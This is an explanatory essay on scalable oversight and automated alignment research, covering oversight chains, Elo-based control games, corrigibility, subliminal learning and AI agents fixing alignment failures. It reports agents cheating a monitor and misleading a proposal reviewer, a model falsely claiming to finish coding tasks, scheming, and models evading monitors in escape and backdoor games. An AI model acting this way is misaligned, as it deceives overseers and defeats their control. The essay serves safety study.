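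The chatbot task is the closest of the three to overseeing AI, because developers train chatbots with reward models, which also predict human preferences. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which would build a chain of reward models. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, reward models give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it is too early to say whether this works better than debate for AI agents in practical use.

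### Which mistakes the student inherits

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) have since studied theoretically how much a student can improve on its teacher, using simple networks in which only the last layer learns. On a scale where 1 is the error of a network that has learned nothing, the student's error in these networks cannot be much smaller than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 might produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but with a teacher at 0.9, the student's error cannot be much lower than 0.81.

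*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student can reach this limit if the task is simple enough for the teacher to learn and training stops at the right time. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with the teacher's error.

These results cover only one step, from a teacher that learned from correct answers, so they don't show that every further step would square the error again. The way the student improves also gives reason to doubt that it would. The student learns most of its teacher's mistakes slowly, so stopping training early leaves them out. The mistakes that remain are the ones it learned quickly, and a similar student would learn those quickly too.

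A teacher's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its value as a teacher. If two spelling teachers make equally many errors, but one makes random slips and the other always writes "recieve", a pupil will probably ignore the slips but learn the wrong spelling. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a broad class of simple learners. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

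Li and Cai also show that the teachers' answers alone may not reveal which case applies. They construct two situations in which each teacher's answers stay the same but the correct answers differ. Learning from a particular teacher reduces the error in one situation and increases it in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct answers from another source, though a small number may be enough.

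### Longer chains

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested bootstrapping on mathematics problems, using models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model into an expert by rewarding correct solutions. Larger student models then wrote their own solutions while a teacher scored every token (a word or part of a word). The table compares students that learned directly from the small expert with students at the end of a chain.

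| Student's size | Accuracy after learning directly | Accuracy after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Three more chains, which used a modified training method, also did worse than direct teaching, so no chain showed any benefit. This is weaker evidence than eight independent trials would be, because the differences are small, each figure comes from a single run, and some chains share their early steps.

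The intermediate models were better at mathematics than the expert but worse at teaching it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from the expert scored 53.0%, against the expert's 39.8%, yet a 3-billion-parameter student did better when the expert taught it. In a separate test, a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6% brought a 7-billion-parameter student to 77.5%. A partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher scored 66.0% but brought the same kind of student to only 73.8%. The intermediate models in the chains may have been worse teachers because each model passes on only part of what the expert learned.

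Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got a substantial gain from a chain. They had a 0.6-billion-parameter model label chess puzzles and trained successively larger students, ending with one of 14 billion parameters. At each step, a small network used the teacher's internal state to estimate how likely each of the teacher's moves was to be correct, and the student trained only on the moves with the highest estimates. When the smallest model was the teacher, about 95% of those moves were correct.

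| Moves used for training | Largest student, taught directly | Largest student, after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The same model scored only 40.0% after training on an equal number of correct solutions. The filter seems to have helped mainly by picking puzzles that were useful to learn from. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the directly taught student still scored 43.6%.

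The filter relies on puzzles with known answers, which come from outside the chain. Without the filter, the chain added only one percentage point. The known answers need not cover the questions the student will learn from. In a one-step experiment, a filter trained on ordinary mathematics problems also worked on harder competition problems, and students gained about 90% as much from the filtered labels as they would have from correct answers. But filters worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To use this method on questions they can't check, people will need checkable questions that are similar enough.

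*Escaping Collapse* (2025) proves that even a poor source of answers can support steady progress over many rounds, provided it keeps supplying new ones. Suppose the source correctly answers at least 10% of the remaining questions in each round. The model learns these answers, and the next round concentrates on the questions it still gets wrong. Each round leaves at most 90% of those questions, so fewer than 1% of the original set remain after 44 rounds. But someone has to identify the questions the model got wrong, and the source must still answer 10% correctly when only the hardest questions are left.

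### Overseeing a model that resists

The students in these experiments were not trying to mislead anyone, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considers a stronger model that tries to defeat its overseer. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next.

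They treat each step as a game and rate the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is O and its opponent's is S, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so with *n* steps its chance of success is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

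A model's rating in a game is different from its general ability, which has its own Elo rating. Suppose each extra point of ability adds one point to a model's rating both as an overseer and as an opponent. Suppose also that the trusted model is 800 points less able than the model people want to oversee, but that overseeing is so much easier than evading oversight that the two are evenly matched in the game. If the trusted model oversees the stronger one directly, in a single step, it then succeeds 50% of the time.

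With five steps, each opponent is only 160 points more able than its overseer, so the overseer leads by 800 − 160 = 640 points and wins 97.5% of the time. The chance that the overseers win all five games is 88.3%.

| Steps | Chance of winning each game | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 77.9% |

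Five steps is the best number here. The overseer would lose 1% of the time even against an equally able opponent, so at some point another step adds more risk than it removes, as in Hooper's chain of reporters. The example also strongly favours the overseer, since few real tasks are likely to let it beat an equal 99% of the time.

### When extra steps help

Let D be the gap in ability between the trusted model and the final one, and let L be the overseer's lead over an opponent of equal ability. L is negative if the opponent has the advantage. To shorten the formula, write *y* for 10^(D/400) and *r* for 10^(−L/400). A chain of *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

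P(*n*) = 1 / (1 + *r* × *y*^(1/*n*))ⁿ,

and a single step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *ry*).

Multiplying out the denominator for a chain of two or more steps gives 1 + *r*ⁿ*y* plus other positive terms. When the opponent wins at least half the time at equal ability, *r* is at least 1, so *r*ⁿ*y* is at least *ry*. The denominator is then larger than for a single step, so the chain is less likely to succeed than a single step. A chain can therefore help only if the overseer has the advantage at equal ability.

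If the overseer has only a small advantage, adding a second step may not help. With a gap of 400 points and an advantage of 100, one step succeeds 15.1% of the time and two steps succeed 13.0% of the time. Two steps do better only when the gap exceeds about 528 points, where both are likely to fail. At a gap of 600, one step succeeds 5.3% of the time and two steps 5.8%.

This calculation assumes that ability helps overseers and the models they supervise equally. If it helps overseers more, their lead grows along the chain, and longer chains become more attractive.

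### Four games

Engels and colleagues estimated these quantities by having language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer; in Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right; in Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program; and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer.

The paper measures general ability by rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A 400-point gap means people prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rates at that gap, using the best number of steps for each game.

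| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is much higher than those for the others, but it is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, so overseers had the advantage only among weaker models. Two steps were therefore best for a middle range of gaps, and one step for larger ones. In all four games, success generally became less likely as the gap grew, even with the best number of steps.

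### How far to trust the estimates

Engels and colleagues measured each game separately and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. In the five-step example, related failures alone would make little difference, because if each game really has a 97.5% chance of success, the chance of winning all five is between 87.7% and 97.5%, however the failures are related. A greater danger is that the later games would have lower chances of success than the formula gives them. An early overseer might miss a fault in its successor, which would then supervise the next model badly.

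The estimates also assume that ratings keep rising in a straight line with ability. This assumption failed in the study's own test case, a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, where ratings stopped rising once models had found that strategy. The real success rates would be lower than the estimates if overseers reached such a limit before their opponents, and higher if opponents reached it first.

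The models resisted oversight because their prompts told them to. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently, and pretending to escape in a written scenario is different from escaping. The faults in Backdoor Code were also simpler than those in real attacks, and people could often spot them easily. So the percentages are better evidence of how the best number of steps depends on the task than of the risk from any real system.

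Even the favourable example would be worrying if developers had to repeat the process. With an 88.3% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding six times in a row is about 47%. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear power, where the American standard is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reactor core damage per year.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later tested a different arrangement, in which several weaker overseers watched one stronger agent. The system became more cautious after each failure, which kept the rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. This works only if someone can recognise the failures.

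The calculation for nested oversight also assumes that a model that has just lost to its overseer is ready to oversee the next model. But a failed escape attempt is no reason to trust a model. Before the next game, developers would have to change the model's aims and find a way to check that they had succeeded.

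## Can a trusted model vouch for its successor?

In the oversight games, every overseer had to defeat a model that was trying to escape control. A chain can instead rely on each model to help make the next one safe.

Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) summarises a proposal of this kind that he had written up the year before. People check an AI simple enough for them to understand, that AI checks a more capable one, and so on up to an AI far beyond human comprehension. The top AI predicts what would happen under a particular moral system, and people decide whether they would accept the outcome. Armstrong divides the work this way because he thinks people are very bad at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he described his approach as replacing the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the somewhat easier problem of trust.

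Armstrong acknowledged major drawbacks. Each AI can improve on its maker only as far as the maker can still understand it. Checking at every level takes time, and anyone who has to start again must start from an AI that people can understand. The chain also draws only on the values people hold now, so Armstrong thought it unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future. He called the procedure "political and imperfect", since the result depends on the decisions people make along the way and on how they make them.

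### An argument by induction

The general argument for such a chain works like a proof by induction in mathematics. It has two premises:

- *Start:* the first model is trustworthy.
- *Step:* every trustworthy model produces a trustworthy successor.

If both are true, every model in the chain is trustworthy, however long the chain gets.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which Agent 0 works with human researchers to gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Developers then deploy Agent 1, which helps to gather the same evidence about Agent 2. People do less of the work each time.

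People have to establish for themselves that Agent 0 is trustworthy, because no earlier model can vouch for it. If Agent 0 is scheming, it can sabotage the research on Agent 1, and the later links then provide no assurance. But Agent 0 is the least capable model in the chain, so it should be the easiest to test.

The second premise requires competence as well as good intentions. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one commenter imagines putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of difficult economic decisions. He might ruin the economy even though his kindness was real. Similarly, an honest model might be poor at judging its successor. "Trustworthy" in the argument therefore has to include skill at producing and checking the next model, and each model has to pass on that skill too. Accordingly, Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment of Agent 1 to cover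 whether anyone will be able to check its research on Agent 2.

Löb's theorem prevents a model from proving in general that an equally strong successor reasons soundly. In practice, the model has to rely on evidence to vouch for its successor, which leaves some risk at each handover. As in Hooper's chain of reporters, these risks add up unless later models can correct the errors of earlier ones.

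### Errors that shrink or grow

Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a corrigible model could vouch for its successor. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted idea of what its overseer wants will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it wrongly believes that its overseer likes long reports, it knows that the overseer would want such mistakes corrected, so it will try to build a successor that understands the overseer better.

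Christiano concludes that the first agent's values don't have to be exactly right, because agents that start with different errors should end up in the same place. He calls the range of starting points that lead there a *basin of attraction*. He compares the chain to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

In a simple model, each handover multiplies the error by a factor *r*. If *r* is 0.8, starting errors of 10 and 20 shrink to about 1 and 2 after ten handovers. If *r* is 1.2, they grow to about 62 and 124.

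New errors may also appear because each model does harder work than anyone has tested it on. Joshua Clymer, who wrote *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, hopes to limit them by making each increase in difficulty small. He asks whether this really helps or only hides one large jump among many small ones. The answer depends on *r*. Suppose the error starts at 10 and the full increase in difficulty adds 25, either all at once or in equal parts. At each handover, the old error is multiplied by *r*, and then the new error is added:

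| Factor *r* | One jump of 25 | Two jumps of 12.5 | Five jumps of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 1.2 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 62.1 |

Small steps help only if the models correct errors faster than they amplify them. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but falls out after a hard one. If models with an error above 30 no longer try to correct themselves, then with *r* at 0.8 the single jump takes the error past 30 and the smaller jumps don't. Clymer doesn't know whether real AI systems behave this way.

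Christiano's argument is also informal, and he admits it has limits. It doesn't cover an agent that accepts correction only as a means to its own goals, because a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's could make the two adversaries. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent that has learned to be corrigible will remain so in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weaker than people might behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the principle it was following. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI would not treat it as a principle to reconsider.

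### When the visible faults run out

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that developers can correct only the errors they can detect. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag, but the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to prepare for the storm.

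An AI that has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals might discover that it doesn't endorse a habit that had always made it look well behaved. If developers saw early signs of this and trained the AI not to show them, they might only be removing the evidence.

We can include this objection in the simple model by dividing the error into two parts. Suppose a model starts with 18 units of error that tests can reveal and 2 that they can't. Each generation halves the visible error, while the hidden error grows by 10%. After five generations, the total has fallen from 20 to 3.8. It then rises to 13.5 after twenty generations and 35 after thirty, even though the tests now show almost no error.

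The post's author thinks this path is almost certain to fail, though he agrees that every fault developers find and fix improves the odds a little. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't warn its developers when it began to notice a problem. The author conceded that it sometimes could, but expects most changes in an AI's motives to be too sudden or messy to catch. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts that a pastor might notice. So the disagreement is partly about whether an AI's motives would change slowly enough for someone to intervene.

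### Proposals for handing over the work

Clymer accepts that the handover is risky but doubts that people can avoid it. If AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, the person who approves their work can only rubber-stamp it. He therefore compares AI overseers with human ones, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. In his view, a handover improves safety if the agents are at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replace. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish than capability, because a model might behave well only while people are testing it.

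Clymer's example is an AI that imitates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. It creates an AI that imitates him doing six months of work, which creates one that imitates him doing a year of work, and so on. Eight doublings would reach 64 years. The people at the start could not control the last AI, so they would have to trust it. Clymer thinks their main job is to make sure the first AI isn't faking its good behaviour, after which each AI would check its successor for the same thing.

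Yudkowsky doubts anyone could train even the first imitation without it becoming dangerous. He compares the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government. Another commenter asked what developers should do if they catch the first AI planning to deceive them. If they train it to stop showing the warning signs, it may just become better at hiding its plans, and they may be unable to tell whether it has. Clymer suggests using one detection method to check whether training against another has worked, but agrees this would require great care.

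Clymer also has arguments that don't rely on the agents' good intentions. For example, developers could have agents monitor one another, so that the agents could rebel only by coordinating without being reported. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power for nearly a decade after becoming widely hated, partly because coordinating against him was difficult. But AI agents might coordinate more easily than people, since similar models can predict one another's decisions. Clymer expects this kind of control to work only for a limited time.

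People can keep control even after AI is able to do the research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), proposes first building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. People could keep checking its work and intervene when they found problems. He thinks this is easier than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that it would speed up the rest of the work. The plan could fail if the AI withheld good research or developers didn't leave enough time to use it.

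Ryan Greenblatt considers a complete handover to AIs in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty. He adapts Christiano's idea into a "Basin of Good Deference", where AIs are corrigible, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. He would hand over to AIs only about as capable as top human experts, because more capable ones would be harder to align.

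Staying in the basin also takes work. Greenblatt measures this work as a tax on progress, which is the effort needed to keep the AIs trustworthy relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. At 50%, an advance that takes two months of capabilities research needs another month of safety research. At 1,000%, it needs another 20 months, and a less careful competitor could get there first. Greenblatt guesses that, with a good start and a lead of perhaps a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

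### What a model passes on

A model can pass on traits that nobody intended it to. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, which contained no reference to owls. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Models with harmful tendencies passed those on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

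Someone who read all of this training data would have found nothing wrong with it, just as a programmer would find nothing wrong with the source code of Thompson's altered compiler. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by generating data with an unrelated model, although that model may have faults of its own.

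Checkers can inherit blind spots too. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to interpret another model's internal states. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle often missed its own base model's fixation but detected the other model's. The same pattern appeared in tests with 20 models that each had a secret word.

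This matters for both premises of the induction. A checker built from an untrustworthy model may miss a fault it shares with the model it is checking. An oracle built from a different model did better here, but the earlier evidence on panels showed that models from different developers still share many mistakes.

### Fixing failures that can be measured

AI agents are already good at mitigating well-understood alignment failures, which is one part of preparing a successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour,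 and used the scores on several benchmarks to propose better ones. They never saw the test questions.

For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

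The agents were not allowed to train the small models on a stronger model's answers. About three quarters of their methods used the small model's own outputs instead. The agents' main contribution was therefore a fast, persistent search for better training methods. Such a search needs a good target, because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others.

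Chen and colleagues came closest to testing how a model prepares its successor when they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

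This is encouraging, but the gap in capability was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The score covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. A more capable successor might have rare faults that nobody has thought to measure, or faults that appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues worry that testing for these delayed faults would take so long that safety would improve more slowly than capability.

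A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a detected attempt. But the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

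Agents have also improved weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a chat dataset, working for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. These agents too had a score to improve, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had the correct answers.

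### Judging work that nobody can easily check

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, as the agents' work did. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but people can run experiments and check predictions. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking carefully about it, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Judging whether a set of tests shows that a new kind of model is safe can involve all three.

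*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers first discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. The paper estimates that people would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck could easily shift a score by ten percentage points.

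TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also uses human choices as its standard, but it compares models with whole research communities. Models read the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers those communities published in 2026. The models were better at finding the directions people pursued than at choosing concrete approaches, and overall they fell well short of the human communities. A proposal that differs from what people did could still be good, so neither test directly shows how well models judge research.

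Bowkis and colleagues think the greatest danger is that everyone will be convinced by a mistaken safety assessment, even though no model is trying to deceive them. Training rewards models for research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task 29% of the time.

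Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion if its findings depend on the same assumption. Suppose a new model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 59,049 to 1. But if all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing, the chance that the model is scheming is about 5%. Debate and amplification don't yet have a good way to combine results that share an assumption.

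It may also become harder to see how a model reached its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. More capable models might not state theirs. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that current models already plan ahead before they write each word, so a future model might consider the consequences of writing down a thought before doing so.

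For now, people make many of the most important judgements. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which AI agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while people choose the goals and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Some evidence comes from the developer's own staff. For example, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 includes a survey of employees who had used the model. As agents take over more of the research, people will have to judge work they understand less well.

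Developers can test whether agents are ready to take over such decisions by using questions that only some people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise agents on problems that experts can judge, then asking the experts how well the supervision worked. Developers could also give agents the early notes from a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. Carlsmith is hopeful that agents can help too, because they could run many experiments to find out which methods of checking research work.
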